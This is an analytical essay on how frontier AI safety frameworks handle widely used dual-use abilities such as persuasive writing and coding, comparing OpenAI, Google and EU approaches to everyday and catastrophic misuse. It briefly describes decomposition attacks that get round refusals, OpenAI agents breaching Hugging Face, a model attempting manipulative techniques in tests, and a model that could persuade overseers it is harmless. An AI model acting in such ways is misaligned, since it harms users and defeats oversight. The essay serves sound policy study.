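# The cost of restricting AI capabilities that millions use, such as persuasive writing and coding

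## Why everyday abilities are hard to fit into safety thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to test new models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or withhold a model's release. Anthropic introduced the first of these frameworks in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

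A safety threshold is a promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy paired levels of capability with protective measures, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put the measures in place before a model reached the next level. (Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026.) OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, which is one that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. If a model opens a new route to severe harm, it is Critical, and the safeguards must be in place during development. For biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical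 threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

One example of a crossing came on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. To reach that level, a model must find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, and monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing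 power as the work it covered. A separate break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had also prompted these steps. On September 3 the company released Astra with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. A crossing therefore takes the developer time and money and changes what users can do with the model, but it need not keep the model from the public.

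### Catastrophes and volume harm

OpenAI reserves its safety thresholds for severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It handles smaller harms through other safety work. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise sets its main thresholds where a model could add to expected harm "at severe scale". Developers measure capability because they can test it before release, when nobody has yet misused the model. However, the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk.

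Most misuse causes volume harm, which is small in each case but large in total because the misuse is frequent. A scam campaign, for example, might reach a hundred thousand inboxes in a day and take money from a few dozen people, and another gang might do the same the next day. An attack on a power grid, by contrast, might happen once in a decade or never, but a single success could cut off electricity to millions of people.

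"Small" here means small compared with a catastrophe. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $17.7 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average is about $39,000 per complaint, enough to ruin a household. Yet the year's total is less than a tenth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, so it would not amount to one severe event by OpenAI's definition. Many victims never file a complaint, and the figures cover only one country, so the worldwide total must be higher.

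It is unclear how much of this involves AI. The FBI counted $893 million in losses from complaints that mentioned AI but acknowledged that the true number could be larger, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Many of the costliest schemes depend on convincing messages, whether a person or an AI writes them. IC3 attributes $3 billion of 2025 losses to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier, $929 million to romance scams, and $797.9 million to impersonation of government officials.

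### Abilities that nearly everyone uses

A dual-use capability can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Pathogen design is the standard example, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may want some of the same knowledge. Persuasive writing and coding are dual-use in a stronger sense, partly because so many people use them. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, and writing is among its leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). For a 2025 working paper, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. Gizmodo reported that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, while computer programming made up 4.2% of messages. The programming figure probably understates how much people code with AI. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the company's consumer statistics tend to underrepresent technical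 work because they omit business accounts and Codex, its coding tool.

Few people need help with pathogens, so a biology safeguard can inconvenience a few thousand laboratories and leave everyone else alone. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay by the security company Irregular, observes that expert-level knowledge matters to a fairly small group, most of whom work for known organisations and can prove it. Far more people use basic techniques, and restricting these achieves less because anyone can learn them elsewhere. Persuasive writing has no similarly small, identifiable group of professional users.

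The other reason is that harmful output can be identical to legitimate output. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, might say that a project deadline is close and that the reader should open the attached file. Legitimate emails often contain the same text. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on dangers to public safety, had already observed that a developer cannot see whether its model's copywriting is helping a company draft internal communications or a propagandist draft disinformation.

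Harmful and harmless code can also be nearly identical. A bank's login page and a fake copy of it may differ only in where the password goes. Irregular points out that a port scanner, which looks for open entrances to a computer network, is just a script that counts through a list plus code that opens a connection. Someone refused the scanner can ask for the two parts separately. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) calls this a decomposition attack and argues more generally that the right response to a request that could be harmless or harmful depends on who is asking and why, which the wording does not reveal.

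Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept a sharp line between writing and biology. They note that most of what a would-be bioterrorist asks concerns ordinary laboratory work, so the only way to ensure that a model doesn't help is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. They are right that both fields have this ambiguity. But even if the two fields don't differ in kind, restricting writing would place a wider burden on users, because refusing to discuss bioengineering would affect one profession and refusing to write emails would affect nearly everybody.

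### What a lower threshold would do

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that most frameworks share a biological threshold based on whether a model significantly enables people of limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. A scam threshold modelled on this one would depend on whether a model significantly helps people of limited skill to defraud others.

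To apply it, the developer has to say which abilities provide that help. For a scammer, they are writing fluently in the victim's language, sounding like a bank or a worried relative, and tailoring the message to the individual. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found in their own small tests that language models could already write persuasive phishing emails for a particular person from publicly available information. Every current general-purpose model can do this, because an assistant that could not write a fluent letter suited to its reader would be of little use.

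If a safety threshold covers ordinary persuasive writing, every general-purpose model crosses it, including the cheap and old ones. The threshold then no longer separates dangerous models from the rest, which was its purpose. Because the developer has tied the safeguard to the ability and not to the crime, it affects everyone who uses the ability, including charities writing appeals and tenants writing to landlords as well as scammers. The same is true of coding if the threshold is low enough to include a model that can build a fake login page.

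When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, its framework lets it consider what other public models can already do. If those models are as capable and have few protections, Google's own release probably adds little risk. This exception would defeat the purpose of a scam threshold, because the condition would hold from the first day. Each developer could observe that its rivals' models write equally good emails and conclude that its own model changes almost nothing. Depending on how strictly companies read their own rules, the low threshold would either burden all users or have no effect on developers.

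A higher threshold avoids this but doesn't cover the scams. Among the nine companies whose policies METR credits with capability thresholds, only Google listed manipulation as a risk, and its threshold requires a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, with added harm at severe scale. A model could write fraudulent invoices in bulk and still fall well below that threshold. Cyber thresholds have a similar gap. Even OpenAI's High level concerns automated operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the automated discovery and exploitation of important flaws, neither of which is needed to set up a fake shop.

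### Ways to restrict an ability, and what they cost

Gating means blocking, weakening or conditioning access to a capability for some or all users. The bluntest method is not to release the model outside the company. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and decides whether to block them. With fallback, the developer sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. With verified access, the developer loosens safeguards for users who have proved their identity or profession. OpenAI planned something similar for Astra, intending to give a group of testers its most advanced cybersecurity functions first.

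In a gentler variant of refusal training, the model gives as much help as it safely can. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that gpt5-r, a model trained this way, scored 9 percentage points higher for safety than OpenAI's earlier o3 on prompts where the user's intent was unclear. However, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that keeping an answer general does not reliably keep it safe. The variant has a more basic limit for everyday misuse, because partial help is often not possible. A general answer about chemistry can leave out the recipe, but a persuasive email has no separate dangerous part to remove, and an incomplete email is of little use to anyone.

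Each of these methods can have two drawbacks, which are easy to confuse. Benefit forgone is the value legitimate users lose when a developer restricts a capability, after accounting for what they can use instead. Over-refusal is the refusal or downgrading of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The first is an amount of value and the second a number of requests, and one can be large while the other is small. If a model declines to write a shopkeeper's stern payment reminder, that is an over-refusal, but little benefit is forgone if she writes it herself in five minutes or asks a rival's model. A company that never releases a model refuses no requests, but the benefit forgone may be enormous. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how much value users lose from a restriction.

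The question in dispute is whether this difference in cost justifies handling catastrophic and everyday misuse with different instruments. There are four main answers:

- Use separate instruments: keep thresholds for catastrophes and treat everyday misuse through usage rules and enforcement, as OpenAI has done with persuasion since April 2025.
- Count volume harm before release, because many small losses can add up to a large one.
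- Verify users, so that what a person can do with a model depends on who that person is.
- Protect the targets, with defences such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, and leave the ability alone.

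## The case for separate instruments for catastrophic and everyday misuse

OpenAI adopted separate instruments for persuasion on April 15, 2025. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, published that day, replaced a capability threshold for persuasion with usage rules and enforcement. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop testing models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people, an ability that might help someone swing an election or run a propaganda campaign.

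### What OpenAI tracks, and why it dropped persuasion

The 2025 framework has three Tracked Categories, the areas in which OpenAI measures a model's abilities before release and prepares safeguards in advance. They are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which the company based partly on a framework from Meta:

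- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it, with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, for that cost or with that little skill.
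- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Scams fail this test whether they are counted one at a time or together. A single scam takes its victim's money at once, but the loss is far too small to be severe. A year of scams costs much more, but the losses build up over months, which gives banks, police and developers time to respond.

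Persuasion is a less obvious case. OpenAI writes only that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criterion they fail. It is probably severity, because OpenAI adds in the same sentence that the framework deals only with risks that meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of Research Categories, which are abilities that fall short of the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on that list because nobody can fully study them without classified information, so persuasion could have been listed too if its only problem were that it is hard to measure. The list does cover one narrow form of persuasion, since the long-range autonomy category includes a model's ability to deceive people when a cyberattack or similar operation requires it.

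It is also debatable whether persuasion meets the other criteria. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Propagandists could already hire writers in 2021, which counts against the risk being new, although OpenAI's wording would treat a large enough fall in cost as new. The last criterion is harder to apply. Journalists may expose an influence campaign while it is still running, but if they expose it after the vote, the election usually can't be rerun.

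OpenAI replaced the threshold with three measures, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its Model Spec, a public set of rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse after release, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. OpenAI also supported bills in Florida and California on recording where AI-made content comes from, because it believes that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

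None of these measures depends on how persuasive a model is. A persuasion threshold would have required OpenAI to hold back a sufficiently persuasive model until its safeguards were ready. The new rules let OpenAI release that model, and a shopkeeper can use its full persuasive ability in an advertisement. A consultant who uses it to manipulate voters breaks the rules even if the writing is poor. Anthropic made a similar choice for coding by leaving fraud outside its cyber classifiers. Several critics called OpenAI's change a mistake, mostly because they think persuasion can do grave harm by itself.

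### Changes since 2025

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, which explains how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts harmful manipulation back on a list of risks, beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. However, OpenAI's treatment of manipulation has barely changed. The company set capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which it believes "may be best addressed" by measures such as monitoring after release.

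Even this lower threshold excludes most of the harm that adds up across many small cases, because it applies only to a single incident. At the FBI's average of about $39,000 per fraud complaint, one incident would have to defraud about 26,000 people to reach $1 billion.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework, it kept the Preparedness Framework and called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On August 18, 2026, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the text no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin (2026) traces that decision to the Hugging Face breach and to Astra's hacking abilities. Neither involves persuasion, so the announcement gives no reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical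 level for cybersecurity.

### The stages of misuse

OpenAI's framework sorts risks into groups but offers little argument for treating the groups differently. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, two researchers at GovAI, had published a fuller argument two years earlier in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They describe a "Misuse Chain" in which a person acquires the capabilities needed for a misuse and carries it out, the misuse harms people, and others respond. Society can intervene at the capabilities, harm or response stage.

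Several groups can act against a phishing email. An AI developer might intervene on capabilities by training its model to refuse to write the email or by closing the accounts of known scammers. Others can limit what the scammer needs besides AI, such as authentic-looking accounts. An email provider can reduce the harm by blocking the message or warning its recipient. If the scam succeeds, a bank might refund the victim while the police look for the sender.

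Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later stages because more information is available by then. A model receives a request for a message about an unpaid invoice. The email provider can also check whether the sender's address imitates one in the recipient's contacts, and the police can find out where the money went. A measure that uses these facts is less likely to affect innocent people. Society deals with most crime in the same way, mainly by finding and punishing offenders rather than trying to remove everyone's means of offending. Exceptions include drones programmed to stop at the edge of forbidden airspace and treaty limits on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

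Later measures can work even when misuse is very frequent. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. Email providers block spam without restricting anybody's ability to write. Responding to an incident can also prevent a repeat. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them where the comments had come from. Partly in response, the US government's portal for public comments now has tests to keep out bots.

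In this scheme, some of OpenAI's rules on persuasion still act on capabilities, since a model that declines to manipulate voters is withholding help. The two-instrument view therefore allows some refusals, but its supporters object when an ability is restricted for everyone because a model has become good at it.

### Weighing misuse against use

Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to estimate it by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

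Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares what a restriction does to misuse with what it does to legitimate use:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse caught ÷ average effect on a legitimate use caught)

The share of legitimate uses caught is the false-positive rate. Multiplied together, the two ratios give the harm prevented for each dollar of legitimate value destroyed. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of building it. (Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio is upside down, but their equation and the rest of their argument use this version.)

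Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 for persuasive writing is malicious, that each malicious request causes $500 of harm, and that each legitimate one is worth $1. The Value Ratio is then 0.05, so legitimate use is worth 20 times as much as misuse costs. If a blocked request loses all its effect, a precise filter that blocks 80% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 40. A crude filter that blocks 60% of malicious requests and 30% of legitimate ones has a ratio of 2.

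Suppose that one request in a billion about pathogens leads to a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and that a legitimate request is worth $10. The Value Ratio is then 20. A developer that blocked requests at random would have a Targetedness Ratio of only 1.

| Restriction | Value Ratio | Targetedness Ratio | Harm prevented per dollar of value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise filter on persuasive writing | 0.05 | 40 | $2 |
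| Crude filter on persuasive writing | 0.05 | 2 | $0.10 |
| Random blocking of pathogen requests | 20 | 1 | $20 |

The precise filter is worth having even though the value of legitimate use far exceeds the harm from misuse. The large number of honest users is therefore not enough to rule out a restriction on writing, and supporters of separate instruments also have to show that a filter cannot be precise. With pathogens, the potential harm is so large that even a very crude restriction is worthwhile. But that result depends heavily on a guess about how often catastrophes happen. If they were a hundred times rarer, random blocking would prevent only 20 cents of harm per dollar of legitimate use lost, and the developer would need a filter at least five times better than chance.

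The Targetedness Ratio also depends on whether users can switch to another model. If a scammer refused by one model can get the same email from another, the refusal prevents little harm. Honest users can switch too, which reduces the benefit forgone. But a scammer who expects to make thousands of dollars has more reason to switch than someone who wants help with a thank-you letter.

Anderljung and Hazell call for research to estimate these quantities but give no estimates themselves. The closest they come is citing a tool that OpenAI released in 2023 to recognise AI-written text, which had a true-positive rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9%, a ratio of about 3. Anderljung and Hazell thought this might be too imprecise to be useful. Because the tool is now old and looked for AI authorship rather than fraud, its results are weak evidence of what a current filter could do.

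### When to limit capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell think that limits on capabilities are sometimes necessary. Their summary gives three conditions: other interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. In the body of the paper they are less strict and say only that each condition strengthens the case for limits.

States try to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons at all, for example, because they lack good alternatives. Missile defence is difficult and may itself provoke a confrontation, and the threat of retaliation could lead to escalation.

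Some products do more harm than good, such as DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people. A restriction that makes such a product worthless is welcome. Other products could do very large harm even if their benefits are larger, such as software that designs drugs and could also design poisons. For these, it is worth spending a lot on a precise restriction that spares legitimate users.

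Targeted measures often don't restrict the ability itself. A developer can keep records that let the police trace a message to its author, or look for suspicious patterns across many of a user's requests instead of judging each one separately. Anderljung and Hazell add that such methods work best if the developer keeps the details secret, just as speed cameras work best when drivers don't know where they are.

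Anderljung and Hazell's case studies lead them to different recommendations for rare and frequent misuse. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules in MegaSyn, a program that designs drugs. Running on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins within a few hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons such as VX. Defending every possible target against a chemical attack is close to impossible, and a response would come after people had died. Anderljung and Hazell therefore recommend keeping such programs on their owners' servers, filtering out highly toxic designs, and letting researchers who need those designs apply for them. They expect controls on the chemicals themselves to matter even more.

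They doubt that restricting a model can do much to prevent spear phishing, in which a criminal tailors a message to one victim. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think the text may be indistinguishable from a legitimate email, and they add that a determined criminal could retrain a model to produce it anyway. They suggest the best protection may be software that scans incoming messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. But they still want developers to log suspicious requests, investigate users who repeatedly make them and restrict some of those users' access.

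Anderljung and Hazell therefore only partly support the case for separate instruments. They predict that limits on capabilities will become more justified as potential harms grow, other defences weaken and filters improve. A supporter of separate instruments can accept this for catastrophic misuse, but better filters would also remove one of the main reasons not to restrict capabilities to prevent everyday misuse.

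### The argument as premises

OpenAI's criteria and Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff fit into one argument, though neither source sets it out in this form:

1. Legitimate use dominates. For abilities such as persuasive writing and coding, legitimate use is far more common than misuse and worth more in total than the misuse costs. (Empirical)
2. Harmful and harmless requests look alike, so a restriction strict enough to stop much of the misuse also blocks a great deal of legitimate use. (Empirical)
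3. Each everyday harm can be corrected afterwards, because others can compensate the victim, punish the offender or prevent a repeat. (Empirical)
4. Catastrophes cannot be corrected afterwards. (Partly empirical and partly a matter of definition)
5. Developers should restrict an ability in advance only if the harm prevented is worth more than the value lost and later measures would not be enough. (A value judgement)

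The conclusion is that developers should use capability thresholds for catastrophes and rules, monitoring and enforcement for everyday misuse.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why restricting everyday abilities blocks a lot of legitimate use, but they cannot by themselves justify separate instruments, because both also hold for much of biology, where most users are honest and a would-be terrorist's questions are mostly ordinary. The two kinds of misuse differ in whether anyone can limit the damage after the first harm. If a scammer sends 100,000 emails a day, the developer can close the account on the second day, and email providers can learn to recognise the message. After a contagious pathogen is released, the disease continues to spread even if the person responsible is stopped.

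In premise 3, correction can mean preventing the next harm, as spam filters do, or compensating the victim, which happens less reliably. Under US law, a cardholder can dispute unauthorised credit card charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell note that this gives banks a reason to invest in security. But the rule does not help people tricked into sending a scammer a bank transfer. If most victims of AI-written scams never recover their money, the premise has to rest on prevention, and what matters is how many people lose money before enforcement catches up.

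Premise 4 is true by definition if "catastrophe" means a harm that meets OpenAI's last criterion. Whether an ability can lead to such a harm is an empirical question. A cyberattack on a hospital network might kill patients within hours, or the staff might restore the system from backups the same afternoon. OpenAI's criterion is slightly broader than the premise because it also covers instantaneous harm that can be repaired later.

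Premise 5 is a judgement about fairness as well as efficiency. Someone who cares more about protecting victims than about inconveniencing users could accept the four factual premises and still want to restrict persuasive writing. The economist Steven Shavell analysed a similar choice in law, between regulating an activity in advance and making people pay afterwards for the harm they cause.

### The charge of commercial convenience

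Separate instruments suit a company that sells persuasive writing and coding. After OpenAI's change, it no longer had to test models for persuasion before release, or risk having to delay a product because it was too persuasive. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organisation to fight manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake and wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues".

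One reply is that people without OpenAI's interests have reached similar conclusions. The anonymous researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn did not work for OpenAI and thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. Two years before the company dropped its threshold, Anderljung and Hazell had favoured defences against phishing that act at a later stage. Their view shows that the argument was not invented to excuse the decision, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted for the same reasons.

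OpenAI has also made sacrifices where its thresholds still apply. Its monitoring of Astra used considerable computing power and interrupted part of the model's training. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company also chose not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions suggest that OpenAI probably doesn't care only about revenue, but they concern risks it kept in its framework, so they are weak evidence about why it removed persuasion. The limits on campaigning and lobbying are more relevant because they turn away paying customers in the area where OpenAI removed the threshold.

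OpenAI's motives matter more for enforcement than for the premises, which are true or false regardless of them. With a threshold, outsiders can check whether OpenAI did what it promised. But when OpenAI investigates misuse after release, it decides how hard to look, which customers to ban and how much to publish. Premise 3 depends on this work, and OpenAI earns money from the accounts it would have to close.

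## The case for counting high-volume harm before release

The opposing view is that developers should assess frequent, smaller harms as well as rare catastrophes before they release a model. One argument is that some harms may be impossible to correct once they begin. Another is that many small losses can add up to more than the expected loss from a catastrophe.

### Waiting until harm has begun

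The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest criticism of OpenAI's 2025 change, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He worries that OpenAI's five criteria postpone work on dangers that are still growing, when a preparedness framework is meant to track risks "long before they become problems".

Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, though OpenAI's own wording points more towards severity. He accepts that a company has good reason to leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he argues that persuasion could prevent its own correction, because the people who would have to stop it might already have been won over. The first version of OpenAI's framework reserved its Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Mowshowitz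 points out that such a model could also convince people that it was not especially persuasive, and he expects the problem to start well below that level.

This is a serious objection to relying on correction after a political campaign. It applies less to scams, because most victims eventually notice that their money is gone, and the banks and police who respond have usually had no contact with the model. Mowshowitz agrees that society and other teams at OpenAI should handle the milder persuasion risks, which the old framework rated Medium. His argument supports early warning of an extreme ability more than it supports counting everyday fraud.

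Oren Etzioni's objection, which he made to Goldman and Kahn, was about "the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models). If models become more persuasive every year, a decision that was reasonable in 2025 may be wrong for later models, and a company that has stopped testing will find out late. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was similarly troubled that companies might stop considering a risk just as their systems came close to posing it.

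Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, came closer to addressing everyday harm. She said persuasion can be gravely dangerous to certain people, such as children or those who know little about AI. A definition of severe harm that starts at thousands of casualties does not cover such harm. But all three were commenting briefly on a new policy, and none estimated how much harm it would allow.

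### Adding up small losses

The argument from volume holds even if models become no more persuasive. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by its cost. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand, which adds $200 million a year in expected losses. If the same model helps scammers take an extra $1,000 from each of 300,000 people a year, it adds $300 million, and that loss is close to certain. A developer that counts only harms above a severity cut-off would prepare for the catastrophe and ignore the scams, although the scams have the higher expected cost.

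With a cut-off, whether a harm counts as severe also depends on how quickly it happens. Under OpenAI's definition, a $200 billion loss is severe if it happens in one day but not if it is spread over ten years at $20 billion a year.

Correcting individual scams may leave total losses unchanged, even if each scam is correctable, as supporters of separate instruments can argue. A bank can refund one victim and the police can arrest one gang, but if another gang takes over its work, losses will be just as high the following year. The fraud losses reported to the FBI remained despite the work of banks, email providers and police.

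The total harm from scams isn't always greater than the harm from a catastrophe. A pandemic could cost trillions, and nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much AI adds to fraud, so we can't conclude that everyday misuse is the larger problem. But a developer can't compare the two by looking only at the size of each incident.

### Harmful manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

When OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament were making a similar complaint about a draft of the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to Goldman and Kahn, the draft had made mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final text, which the European Commission published that July, restored a related duty. Under its safety chapter, companies must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation,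 according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of that chapter.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission says companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

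The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone strategically distort what people believe or do, using persuasion, deception or personalised messages aimed at large groups or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

No particular level of ability triggers the assessment. A company must complete it before putting any covered model on the European market, in four steps:

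1. It gathers evidence from outside the model, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts.
2. It tests the model, using methods such as simulations or studies of how much the model helps people. The testers must get at least as much out of the model as the likely misusers could, and qualified outside evaluators must normally run tests too.
3. It works out how the harm might happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities beside a range of losses in euros.
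4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has written in advance.

For harmful manipulation, those criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 seems to conflict with this requirement because it sets no tiers for manipulation. The Code allows other methods that achieve equal or better results, so OpenAI might argue that its alternative is just as safe.

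Under the Code, a company that finds the risk unacceptable may not proceed until it has reduced that risk. It must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall it. These consequences are strong, but the company decides where unacceptable risk begins. It sends its full report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and must publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The Code therefore does not guarantee that the public will see a manipulation result for any 2026 model.

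Parts of the Code seem to cover mass fraud. Samwald and colleagues include economic security among the interests that companies should consider, and they say a model's reach can make a risk systemic. Speed and irreversibility also count towards a systemic risk, but neither is required, whereas OpenAI's criteria require at least one of them.

However, the AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older models can already write phishing emails, so ordinary scams and spam probably fall outside this definition. The experts who led the Code's drafting urged the Commission to clarify that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The Code might still cover a new kind of fraud that only the best models make possible, such as one agent holding 100,000 convincing conversations at once and adapting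 each to its victim.

### Google's capability level for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The level requires large changes in belief and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model", as well as harm at severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the level exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage.

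Google sets a lower alert threshold for early warning. A model that reaches this threshold might reach the full level before the next round of tests, so Google examines the model more closely and prepares a response.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests in which the company recruited 610 people online and recorded their opinions on an assigned topic. Some then talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Afterwards, the company measured whether their opinions had changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

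In a separate automated test with simulated users, Gemini 3 Pro tried manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study with people found no significant difference in how well the two models persuaded. More attempts at manipulation do not necessarily mean more success, which is a reason to test the effect on people directly.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The ratio compares the odds that people changed their minds after talking with the chatbot with the odds after reading flashcards. If 20% of the flashcard readers had changed their minds, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of the chatbot users did. The model stayed below the alert threshold, but the card doesn't give the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much room was left. The commentary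 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework more broadly for depending on internal judgement with little external accountability.

A model that reached the full level would need safeguards before public release, such as monitoring, action against abusive accounts or identity checks. Google would have to assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body would have to approve the release. Google also recommends a level of security meant to stop criminals and insiders from stealing the model. It advises against costlier security because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for handling persuasion outside its framework, whereas Google uses them to choose less costly security and continues to test its models.

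Ordinary scams fall outside Google's level too. Its researchers consider economic harm to individuals when they think about manipulation, but they look only for routes to severe outcomes. The level's wording also fits a chatbot that talks with its victim better than a model that writes an email for a criminal to send. Google considers how often people try to misuse such models only after a model has reached the level, and it requires stronger safeguards if those attempts are frequent.

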